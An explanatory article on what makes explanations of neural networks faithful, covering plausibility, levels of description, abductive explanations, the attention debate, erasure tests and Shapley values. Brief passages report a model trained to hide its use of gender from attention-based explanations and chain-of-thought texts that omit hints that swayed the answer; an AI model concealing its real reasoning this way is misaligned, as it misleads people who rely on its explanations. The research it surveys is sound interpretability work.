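# What it means for an explanation of a neural network to be faithful

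## What an explanation can be faithful to

An explanation of a neural network is faithful when it accurately represents how the network reached its output. The term comes from interpretability research, the branch of machine learning that tries to make trained models understandable to people. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines the rules of that arithmetic by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good enough. Engineers who can read every weight may still not know why the network rejected a loan application or classified a film review as positive.

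*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviewed more than 110 explanation methods for natural language processing (NLP) alone, the field that deals with text and speech. It judged the methods by their faithfulness but found no consistent, formal definition of the term. Most researchers start from the informal definition in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), under which a faithful interpretation accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Nearly every term in that definition, especially "reasoning process", has turned out to need a more precise meaning.

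### Faithfulness and plausibility

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose a bank's neural network refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode. To give applicants a reason, the bank trains a second network on explanations that loan officers wrote for their own past decisions. This second network receives the application and the decision, and produces the sentence "The applicant's income is too low for a loan of this size." A loan officer might well have written that sentence, but it is unfaithful because the refusal depended on the postcode. The second network was trained only to imitate loan officers, and nobody checked its output against what happens inside the first network, so it could give the true reason only by luck.

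Jacovi and Goldberg use this arrangement, a text generator trained on human explanations, as an example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness. Lyu and colleagues give an extreme example of each property without the other. A printout of all the network's weights would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody. If the intended readers were instead asked which features they would use themselves, and their answers were presented as an account of the model, they would find the explanation convincing even though it had nothing to do with the network.

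When an explanation looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the explanation is wrong or the network behaves oddly. Suppose an explanation attributes a network's classification of a film review to the words "the" and "a", and not to "awesome". The explanation may be wrong, or the network may in fact rely on "the" and "a", perhaps because of some accident in its training data. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement altogether. They reason that people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

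The practical worry is that an explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An experiment by Pruthi and colleagues (2020), which Lyu and colleagues recount, shows how someone could cause this kind of mistake deliberately. They trained a model to put very little attention on "he" and "she" while still using gender to make its predictions. Anyone who took the attention weights as the explanation would have concluded that the model was free of gender bias.

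Researchers also now use generated text to describe a model's insides. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, use two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation (the list of numbers at one layer at one moment) and writes a short English description of it. The other copy tries to recover the original numbers from the description, and training rewards the pair when the recovery is close. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that this reward does not require readable English. The fluency comes from a preliminary round of training on summaries written by the language model Claude, and from a penalty for drifting away from their style. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can carry enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.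 The reward does not test whether the description is true. This is still a milder case than the bank's, because the recovery step ties the text to something inside the network, and Anthropic's researchers backed their main findings with other methods.

There is also experimental evidence that the same training can affect plausibility and faithfulness differently. *Explanation-guided learning* tries to improve a model by acting on its explanations as well as its answers during training. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), training objectives that acted directly on the explanations made them more plausible fairly reliably, but made them more faithful only for some combinations of dataset, network and explanation method. The test of faithfulness was to alter the input and observe the effect.

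### The word and its neighbours

Jacovi and Goldberg credit the phrase "faithful interpretability" to Harrington and colleagues (1985) and say that Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) reinforced it. The 1985 work is a volume on the logician Harvey Friedman's research in the foundations of mathematics, where an interpretation is a translation of one formal theory into another. The book is therefore probably a source for the phrase more than for the idea. The 2016 paper is much closer to present usage. Its method, LIME, explains a single output by fitting a very simple model to the complicated model's behaviour on similar inputs.

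Faithfulness has several near-synonyms. The most common is "fidelity", which some authors use to mean exactly the same thing. Others use it more narrowly, for explanations that can themselves make decisions, such as a decision tree. Fidelity is then the share of cases in which the tree and the network make the same decision. Murdoch and colleagues (2019) prefer "descriptive accuracy", and "reliability" is also used. Plausibility is also called "persuasiveness".

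### Kinds of explanation

The explanations in dispute take very different forms. One is the *heat-map*, or feature attribution, which gives each part of the input an importance score. For the review "The plot is thin but the acting is wonderful", it might give "wonderful" a high score, "thin" a negative score and "is" a score near zero. For images, it scores pixels or regions, and researchers often display the scores as colours, hence the name.

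A *rationale* (or highlight) picks out a subset of the input as the basis of the output, without assigning scores. Here it might be "the acting is wonderful". Heat-maps and rationales both describe the input, but not what the network does with the words.

A *circuit* is a subset of the network's internal components that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a given task. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) describe the search for circuits as finding sparse subgraphs of a model that correspond to specific behaviours. A sparse subgraph contains only a few of the model's many parts and connections.

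Individual components are often hard to interpret because each may contribute to many unrelated computations. Researchers can instead train a more readable network to imitate parts of the original, substitute it for those parts, and trace the computation through the resulting *replacement model*. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic's researchers replaced one type of layer, the multi-layer perceptron, with a *transcoder*, a sparse network (one with few units active at once) trained to predict a layer's output from its input. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the technique to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answers "Austin", and the traced graph includes a unit associated with Texas that becomes active as an intermediate step. Šekrst and Geld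 note that such a graph primarily explains the substitute, and applies to the original only to the extent that the substitute is faithful to it.

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. It differs from everything above because the model under study produces it while answering, and later parts of the answer can depend on it. It therefore deserves more attention than the bank's second network. But it is still text from a system trained on human writing, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that, like any other explanation, it may be fluent and coherent yet miss the computations that led to the output.

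### Three levels of description

Suppose a pupil multiplies 23 by 14 and gets 322. We could describe only the inputs and outputs by saying that the pupil gives the product of any two whole numbers. We could also describe the steps. The pupil might start from zero and add 23 fourteen times, passing through 23, 46, 69 and so on, or might use the school method of working out 4 × 23 = 92 and 10 × 23 = 230 and adding those. Both procedures give the right product for every pair of whole numbers, so no list of questions and answers can show which one the pupil used.

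How the pupil writes the intermediate numbers is a separate fact about the calculation. A pupil who multiplies by repeated addition might keep the running total in decimal or in binary, where 23 is 10111 and 322 is 101000010. Either way, the pupil gets the same totals in the same order.

An explanation can describe a network at three levels: its input-output behaviour, its algorithm and its representations. It can be right at one level and wrong at another. Suppose a pupil works out 14 × 23 by long multiplication. The explanation "this pupil adds 23 fourteen times" predicts the correct answer but misdescribes the pupil's steps. Lyu and colleagues give the example of sorting algorithms, which sort the same list into the same order by different steps, and they find it counter-intuitive that one explanation should fit them all.

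The best-known scheme of this kind comes from Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who worked on vision. He held that fully understanding any information-processing device requires three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. The computational level covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill, for instance, that the order of the goods should not matter and that buying nothing should cost nothing. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the device computes it, such as by using Arabic numerals, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The implementational level covers the physical machinery. A cash register full of transistors may run the same algorithm as a child with a pencil, on very different hardware.

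Input-output behaviour is close to Marr's computational level, but it includes the model's mistakes, while the computational level concerns the problem and its proper solution. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which applies Marr's scheme to language models, reports an example. When GPT-4 was asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. "It counts the letters" is a fair statement of the task, but it is wrong as a description of the behaviour on most lists of 29.

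At the other end, a network's implementation causes little controversy. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) identify it with matrix multiplications and the chips that carry them out, about which researchers already know essentially everything in formal terms. Ku and colleagues also place artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level, so a given circuit's level depends on which scheme is used.

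Marr's middle level contains two of the three kinds of fact about the pupil, the representation and the algorithm. Marr had a good reason to keep them together, since the choice of algorithm often depends on the representation. Multiplication is fairly easy in Arabic or binary numerals and hard in Roman ones. The school method splits 14 into 10 and 4 because decimal notation already does so. In binary, the same method splits 14 into 8, 4 and 2, and the partial products become 184, 92 and 46, so the steps change. With repeated addition, changing the notation changes only the written symbols. Yet Marr also observed that several algorithms are usually available for a given representation, and his earlier paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) had proposed four levels, with algorithms at a separate level.

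Some current disputes about faithfulness depend on distinguishing what a model represents from the algorithm it uses. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three mid-sized language models add. They reported that the models represent numbers as points along a generalised helix, a kind of spiral, and that changing the helix affects the sums. They then proposed that the models use a "Clock" algorithm, which manipulates the helices for *a* and *b* to get the helix for *a* + *b*. Both findings about the helix could be true even if the models combine the numbers in some other way.

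Researchers who analyzed small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) came to conflicting conclusions about whether different networks learn the same solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to comparisons that did not distinguish between levels, and describes an abstract solution shared by circuits that look different in detail.

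### The two questions in dispute

Jacovi and Goldberg called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and asked for a graded scale of faithfulness. They had found that researchers mostly treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, relied on one or more of three assumptions about how models reason, and kept finding counterexamples to whichever method they tested.

Standards of faithfulness also differ in what an explanation has to match. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a behavioural standard, under which an explanation is faithful if reading it helps people predict the model's answers to similar questions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the steps in the explanation to match the steps in the model. This is mechanistic faithfulness, which they call "explanatory faithfulness". Someone interested in the helix might also require the explanation to describe the model's representations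 correctly.

The answer to either question limits the possible answers to the other. If only outputs have to match, "half faithful" could mean agreement on half of the inputs. If the method has to match, the term is much less clear, because it is hard to say what would be halfway between repeated addition and the school method of multiplication.

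## Whether faithfulness is yes-or-no or a matter of degree

### The case for a strict standard

People who call an explanation method faithful usually mean that its explanations are right for every input and every model of the kind it was designed for. A single counterexample refutes that claim, even if the method does well overall and gets 99 explanations in 100 right.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that a counterexample always exists when the explanation is a separate model meant to reproduce most of the behaviour of a black box (a model too complicated or too secret for people to understand). If the explanation agreed with the black box on every input, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the black box any more. So an explanation that is simpler than the black box must be wrong about part of it.

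Rudin was writing about courts, hospitals and lenders, where someone has to act on a single case. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a judge deciding one defendant's case cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong for that defendant. People do rely on evidence of this quality, including medical tests, but 90% is an average, and the errors may well cluster among unusual defendants, whose cases most need explaining. Rudin advises using a model that people can read. A list of three rules, using only age and number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score in American courts that uses more than 130 factors.

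On this view, agreement is necessary but not enough. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. The rule "this person will be arrested because they are black" could match the model's predictions fairly well even though the model never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS of depending on race because race mattered in a linear model it had fitted to COMPAS scores.

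Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, puts the argument from simplicity into mathematical form. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. Rao proves that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, then the function g differs from f on at least one input. If g agreed with f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

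However, the theorem compares the explanation with the shortest program for the function, not with the actual network. For example, a network with a million weights might have learned to add two numbers, and "it adds the two numbers" would be a perfectly accurate account of its behaviour and far shorter than the weights. Rudin would reply that such a model was interpretable all along. That is a fair use of the term, but it means that a network's size does not show whether a perfect explanation of it would be unreadable. There is also no general way to compute the length of the shortest program, so the theorem rarely settles this question for a given network.

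### Explanations that come with a proof

Some researchers have kept the strict standard but narrowed what an explanation covers. An *abductive explanation* applies to one input rather than the whole model. It is a minimal set of input features whose values guarantee the model's output, whatever the other features are. *Slice and Explain* (2026) gives the usual definition. Suppose a network classifies an input with features x₁, …, xₙ as c, and each feature can range between a lower and an upper limit. A set of features is an abductive explanation if the network assigns class c to every input within the limits that matches the original on that set, and if removing any one feature from the set breaks this guarantee.

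Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, analyze a toy network with three inputs between 0 and 1 and two possible classes. For the input (0, 1, 1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46, so the network picks class 2. If the second and third inputs stay at 1 while the first varies, class 2 scores between 46 and 55 and class 1 between 15 and 22, so the network still picks class 2. Fixing only the third input at 1 is also enough, since class 2 then never scores below 37 and class 1 never scores above 22. "The third input is 1" is therefore provably sufficient for this network's output, which makes it an abductive explanation.

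The same output can have several such explanations. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where fixing x₁ guarantees the output, and so does fixing x₂ and x₃ together, though neither x₂ nor x₃ is enough alone. Both sets are minimal, because removing any member breaks the guarantee, but {x₁} is smaller. Two people could therefore explain the same decision differently and each prove that their explanation guarantees the output.

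To find an abductive explanation, researchers usually start with all the features fixed and try letting them vary one at a time. At each step a verifier, a program that proves facts about networks, either proves that the output still cannot change or finds an input where it does, in which case the feature stays in the explanation. The features are tested in sequence because, as Boumazouza and colleagues point out, two features can each be irrelevant alone but critical jointly, so it isn't safe to use the quicker method of testing each feature separately and releasing all the harmless ones together. The number of queries therefore grows with the number of features, and each query is an NP-complete problem, for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case.

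Bassan and colleagues sped this up by merging neurons that behave alike. They build the smaller network so that any set of features sufficient for it is provably sufficient for the original, and they split merged neurons again wherever the smaller network is too coarse. They compared their method on 100 images with Anchors and SIS, two older methods that look for sufficient features by sampling. The table shows the share of each method's explanations that were sufficient and the average time per explanation.

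| Method | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25%, 0.6 seconds | 3%, 1.2 seconds | 17%, 0.1 seconds |
| SIS | 22%, 5 minutes | 0%, 9 minutes | 6%, 1.6 minutes |
| Verifier on the original network | 100%, 3.5 minutes | 100%, 31 minutes | 100%, 6.5 hours |
| Verifier with merged neurons | 100%, 2 minutes | 100%, 20 minutes | 100%, 2.8 hours |

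The 100% figure holds by construction because the verifier rejects anything it cannot prove, and the sampling methods were not designed to provide a proof. Still, reading their output as "these features were enough" would have been wrong for at least three-quarters of the images.

Much of the recent work also proves something weaker than the definition above, because it lets the features outside the explanation take only values close to their original ones. Boumazouza and colleagues let each pixel change by at most 0.05 for handwritten digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is barely visible. Under these limits, their explanations for one digit network averaged 114 of the image's 784 pixels and took 34 seconds, compared with 160 pixels and 57 seconds for VeriX+, the best earlier tool. VeriX+ found smaller explanations on one of the four networks, but more slowly.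 The guarantee for those 114 pixels doesn't cover noticeable changes to the rest of the image.

Boumazouza and colleagues also produced the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper kind of image network, on small photographs. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026), however, a search with a standard logic solver still took hours, and the researchers turned to a different solver. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) found that the run time of VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+, grew only moderately with the number of layers, but its test of larger images used a network with two hidden layers of 50 units each. All of these networks are far smaller than a language model with billions of weights, and Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models.

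One way to relax the standard is to ask for a high probability instead of a guarantee. In *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), a set of features S is a δ-sufficient reason for the answer f(x) if

Pr( f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ) ≥ δ,

where z has the same values as x on S and takes its other features at random from a chosen distribution. Setting δ = 1 gives back the exact notion. The relaxation does not make the computation easy, and *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) considers it unlikely that anyone will be able to compute such sets exactly in practice.

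The relaxation shows that part of the disagreement is about whether a number such as 0.95 belongs in the explanation or in the verdict on it. If the explanation is "with these features fixed, the answer stays the same at least 95% of the time", it is either true or false. If the explanation leaves the number out, the number can instead measure how faithful the explanation is.

### Refutation by counterexample

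Most explanation methods come with no proof that they are faithful, so researchers have to test them. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many of the tests depend on unstated assumptions about when two reasoning processes are the same. One of these, which they call the *Model Assumption*, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If so, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions, and an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's own.

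The *Prediction Assumption* concerns a single model and inputs that resemble each other. It holds that the model's decisions on them are alike exactly when it reasoned about them in a similar way, so a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Kindermans and colleagues (2019), for instance, shifted every input by a constant and checked whether the explanations changed while the decisions stayed the same. (The remaining assumption, which concerns heat-maps, is the linearity assumption.)

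One direction of the "if and only if" is safer than the other. Two models that reason in the same way give the same answers, and this is enough to reject an explanation whose decisions differ from the model's. It is much more doubtful that two models that give the same answers must reason in the same way. Repeated addition and long multiplication always give the same products, so an explanation method that correctly told them apart would fail a test based on this assumption. Lyu and colleagues reject the test for this reason. They accept several other tests as necessary conditions for faithfulness, so a method that fails any of them is unfaithful. A method that passes them all may still be unfaithful, although each pass should raise our confidence somewhat.

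A dispute about *attention*, a component of many language models, involved both assumptions. Attention gives each input word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and mixes the information from the words in those proportions. The weights look like a ready-made heat-map, and many researchers used them as one.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) changed the attention weights in trained models and left everything else fixed. In one experiment they randomly shuffled the weights among the words. In another they searched, for each input, for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction almost the same. They often found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction, and attention correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance. If two incompatible attention heat-maps fit the same input and prediction, it is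 hard to see why the original should count as the reason for the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg read this as a use of the Prediction Assumption.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the model had learned its attention weights together with all its other weights, so swapping in new ones removes the connection that made attention look explanatory. They also thought the search was too easy, because it could choose new weights for each input separately and nobody had shown that any single model would produce them all. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), the work on the model that hid its use of gender, makes a similar point: nobody would rely on the alternative weights as an explanation, since the model never produces them. Jain and Wallace also hadn't measured how much attention varies between ordinary training runs, so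 it was unclear how unusual their alternatives were.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then set a harder test, which Jacovi and Goldberg connect with the Model Assumption. They trained a second model to imitate the first model's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. This produced counterexamples, but according to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the adversarial attention performed less reliably than the attention the original model had learned. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the case against attention remained unproven. They also argued that attention offers one of several possible explanations, so the existence of another does not refute it.

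The dispute continues. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) still sees a threat to faithfulness in the fact that different attention weights can give the same prediction, because this rules out explanations of the form "had the attention been different, the answer would have been different".

### Leaving things out and getting things wrong

Jacovi and Goldberg expected the steady run of counterexamples to continue for every interpretation method. They argued that an interpretation approximates the model's reasoning, so by definition it loses information, and by the pigeonhole principle it must deviate from that reasoning on some inputs.

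By the pigeonhole principle, if there are more possible ways of reasoning than possible explanations, at least two different ways of reasoning must share an explanation. That explanation could still be accurate about both.

If the bank's network multiplies the applicant's name by zero, the explanation "The answer does not depend on the name" is exactly true for every applicant. It is also true of countless other networks, some of which rely on income and some on postcode, and it leaves out nearly everything about how the bank's network decides. The argument that lost information implies error therefore also needs the premise that the explanation is meant to specify the network's reasoning on every input.

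Some authors include this premise in their definitions. Rao defines an explanation as a function from inputs to outputs that approximates the model, so it must give an output for every input. Rudin's separate models must do the same. The conclusion is right for explanations of this kind, since one that is much simpler than the network must be wrong on some inputs. An abductive explanation also discards most of the information about a network, but it is only a claim that certain features are sufficient for the network's output, and that claim can be true without exception.

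A related disagreement concerns chains of thought. In a common test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A and its reasoning text does not mention the hint, they call the text unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test on three small and mid-sized models and found that it labelled at least 80% of such texts unfaithful. They object that the test counts incomplete texts as unfaithful, even though any short text must leave out most of what a large network computes.

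To support this distinction, Zaman and Srivastava sampled many reasoning texts for each question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned it came close to 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. With hints hidden in the formatting or the metadata, extra samples made little difference. The distinction is sound, but the sampling supports it less strongly than they suggest. Even if a model mentions the professor in some texts, whether a text that omits the professor is merely incomplete depends on what that text claims. "Option A fits the second clue" can be true whether or not the hint mattered, but most readers would take "I chose A because it fits the second clue" as the whole reason for the choice.

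Allowing explanations to be true but partial answers the pigeonhole argument against the strict standard, but it also makes the standard easy to meet. "The output depends on the weights" is true of every neural network, and the set of all input features is always sufficient for the output. Research on formal explanations deals with this by asking for small sets. Boumazouza and colleagues treat fidelity as a hard constraint that the verifier enforces, so they can rank explanations only by the size of the set. Their explanations are all equally true and differ in quality only in how far they narrow down the features sufficient for the output.

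### Degrees with a threshold

For methods without such guarantees, Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to be able to say that a method is faithful enough to be useful, and they proposed two kinds of scale. One compares a method's faithfulness across models and tasks. For example, a method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for question answering.

Studies of attention give some evidence that faithfulness varies by task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training to new tasks. The method had produced very different attention for classification, but it failed to do so for question answering or for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. This pattern is the reverse of the one in the film review illustration. A better search might still have found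 counterexamples for these tasks.

The other scale runs across the input space. A method that is unreliable overall may be reliable for a certain group of similar inputs, or for a single input. There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Rao proves that, at any given level of complexity, the best explanation for the neighbourhood of one input has a worst-case error no larger than that of the best explanation for all inputs. If the neighbourhood is so small that the model's output barely changes within it, a single number will do. (Rao also states that explanations of larger neighbourhoods stay very simple, but the proof leaves out the cost of storing the model's values there.)

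This second proposal partly meets Rudin's worry about the judge, who needs to know about one defendant and has little use for an average over all of them. But Jacovi and Goldberg ask for a measure of both the extent and the likelihood of faithfulness, which are easy to confuse. "There is a 90% chance that this explanation is entirely right" expresses uncertainty about a yes-or-no fact, so someone who holds the strict view can accept it, and the judge would respond by looking for more evidence. "This explanation is 90% right" makes faithfulness a matter of degree, and the judge would ask which tenth is wrong.

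Even if faithfulness is a matter of degree, setting a threshold gives a yes-or-no verdict. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this for heat-maps. It scores how well a method's heat-map matches what a model uses, and calls the method faithful for a class of models if the score is at least γ on every model in the class. A single model with a score below γ is therefore a counterexample that refutes the method. But a method that is imperfect on every model may have no such counterexample and still pass.

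Setting γ at 100% recovers the strict view. A court may want a threshold close to that, while an engineer looking for bugs can accept a much lower one. Both sides can accept this difference because it depends on what the explanation is for. They can also disagree about whether a method must reach the threshold on every model and input or only on average. An average hides rare failures, but it is almost impossible to confirm that a method meets the threshold in every case. Zhang and colleagues admit that their own test can show only that a method fails.

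The harder disagreement is about what the score measures. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on pictures with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy on its training data by using only the objects at the edge, so a heat-map that highlighted every relevant object would have been wrong. They therefore built networks whose weights they set by hand. One of these counts the pixels of certain colours, so they know exactly which pixels matter and can score a heat-map against the truth. Nobody has that knowledge for a network that learned its own weights, so two researchers who agree on γ can still disagree about whether the score they compare with it measures faithfulness.

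## Heat-maps, rationales and the assumption of separate contributions

A heat-map gives each word a single number for its contribution. If a word's effect depended on which other words were present, no single number would describe its contribution, and even someone who knew exactly how the network worked could not fill in the heat-map. Heat-maps therefore depend on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the *linearity assumption*, which is that "certain parts of the input are more important to the model reasoning than others" and that "the contributions of different parts of the input are independent from each other". Jacovi and Goldberg conclude only that heat-maps can be faithful under certain circumstances. In a footnote, they say that they do not necessarily endorse the assumption, and list it because parts of the literature use it.

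It is a modest assumption that some parts of an input matter more than others. Removing the word "the" from a review, for example, usually doesn't change a sentiment classifier's output. The assumption fails for some networks, such as one that computes whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, because every bit matters equally.

Independence is much more demanding. The model's output must have the form

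f(x) = b + c₁(x₁) + … + cₙ(xₙ),

where b is a constant and each contribution cᵢ depends on only one part of the input. Researchers call such a model *additive*, which is a better word than "linear", because each contribution may follow a curve. In a loan model, for example, income might help up to a certain level and make no difference above it. Independence in this sense is also a fact about the model and not about the data. Two words can always occur together and still contribute separately.

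A heat-map relies on both assumptions if its scores are meant as amounts. So does a rationale made of the k highest-scoring words, because choosing words this way assumes that the k best individual words also form the best set. Suppose a review calls a film "superb" twice, and either mention is enough for a positive classification. Deleting one mention changes nothing, so a method that deletes words one at a time gives both a score of zero, and neither gets into the rationale. A rationale judged by whether the whole set of words supports the answer relies only on the assumption of unequal importance, and it can include one "superb" without the other. Abductive explanations are sets of this kind, as are the rationales of select-then-predict models, which first choose some of the words and then answer from those alone.

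Repetition like this is common in long prompts for language models. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that methods that score each part of a prompt separately became unreliable when researchers added redundant material to prompts for open models such as GPT-2 and Mistral.

### Testing by erasure

Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat-map as a claim about which parts of the input matter more, and researchers can test that claim by *erasure*. They delete the highest-scoring parts and expect the model's decision to change, or delete the lowest-scoring parts and expect it to stay the same. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency put numbers on this. If f is the model's score for its original answer, x is the input and r is the rationale, then

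comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r),

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone).

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the score falls a lot when the rationale is removed, and low sufficiency, because the score hardly falls when only the rationale is kept.

Researchers now run similar tests on language models that answer from documents. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two of them. One removes the highest-ranked pieces of context and measures how much less likely the model's original response becomes. The other, called LDS, checks whether the scores predict the relative effects of removing different parts of the context. Predicting the effect of removing a set of words by adding up their separate scores assumes that the words contribute independently, whereas measuring that effect does not.

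### The phrase "not bad"

A two-word example is enough to show what goes wrong without independence. Suppose a sentiment model gives these scores, where positive numbers mean a favourable review:

| Words the model sees | Score |
|---|---|
| neither word | 0 |
| "not" | 0 |
| "bad" | −1 |
| "not bad" | +1 |

Deleting "not" from the full phrase lowers the score by 2, and deleting "bad" lowers it by 1. These effects add up to 3, but the full phrase scores only 1 more than no words. The effects of single deletions therefore cannot serve as shares of the total.

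*Shapley values* do divide the total exactly. They come from game theory, where they share out a payoff among players who earned it together. To find a word's Shapley value, we add the words one at a time, note how much the score changes when that word arrives, and average this over every possible order. For n words and a score v(S) for each set of words S, the value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

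where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and the factorials count the orders in which exactly the words in S come before i.

The two words can be added in only two orders. If "not" comes first, the score stays at 0, and "bad" then raises it by 1. If "bad" comes first, the score falls by 1, and "not" then raises it by 2. The Shapley value of "not" is the average of 0 and 2, which is 1, and that of "bad" is the average of 1 and −1, which is 0. The two values add up to the phrase's score, as they should. But a heat-map of them would leave "bad" blank, and a reader would naturally conclude that the word made no difference, even though deleting it takes the score from 1 to 0.

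The *interaction* between the words is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects leave out:

v("not bad") − v("not") − v("bad") + v(neither) = 1 − 0 + 1 + 0 = 2.

In an additive model this would be zero. The best additive formula for these scores predicts ½ when "not" is present and −½ when it is absent, and ignores "bad". It is wrong by ½ on all four rows of the table, so its squared errors add up to 1. The scores average 0, and their squared distances from that average add up to 2, so the formula explains half of the variance.

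The Shapley values are even less accurate when used as a formula. Starting from 0 and adding 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad" gives predictions of 0, 1, 0 and 1. The squared errors total 2, which is no better than predicting the average every time. Shapley values must add up to the right total for the full phrase, but their sums can be wrong when words are missing.

The two erasure measures also rank the rationales "not" and "not bad" differently. "Not" has the higher comprehensiveness, 2 compared with 1, because removing only "not" leaves a negative word behind. "Not bad" does better on sufficiency, where lower is better, with 0 compared with 1.

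### Interactions in trained models

Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, give a similar example from a random forest trained to predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. It gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 0.964 probability of survival. They explained this prediction by fixing his features one at a time and recording each change in the average prediction. With the order sex, class, age, his class lowered the prediction by 6.6 percentage points and his age raised it by 81.2. With the order sex, age, class, his age raised it by 26.6 points and his class by 48. The order alone determined whether travelling second class counted for or against him. Gosiewska and Biecek prove that a Shapley value is the average of such contributions over all orders, so it doesn't show that they disagree.

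SHAP, the most widely used method based on Shapley values, gave the boy's age and class positive scores and his sex a negative one. LIME gave all three the opposite signs.

Gosiewska and Biecek's own method, iBreakDown, looks for interacting pairs of features and scores each pair as a unit. It credited age and class together with 53.5 points. This helps but does not remove the problem. Because the contributions must still add up to the same total, the boy's sex gets about +2 points, compared with −19 in both earlier orders. His sex must therefore interact with the pair as well.

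To find out how common interactions are, Gosiewska and Biecek ran iBreakDown on 28 tabular datasets, with four models per dataset and 50 cases per model. They report that about 71% of the 5,600 explanations contained interactions, but the counts in their tables add up to only 36%. The figure was 51% for random forests and still 15% for the simplest models, which were additive by design. They attribute these false detections to correlations in the data. Interactions were therefore common, but the method detected none in most of the explanations.

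### When the scores answer another question

Heat-maps have other difficulties besides interactions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies what a user can learn from them about how a model would respond to a change in one feature. For example, a person refused a loan may want to know whether a higher income would help, or a hospital whether its X-ray model reacts to a watermark.

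Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over some reference data, called the baseline. A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. This condition applies to the method and does not require the model to be additive, so it is different from the linearity assumption. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way.

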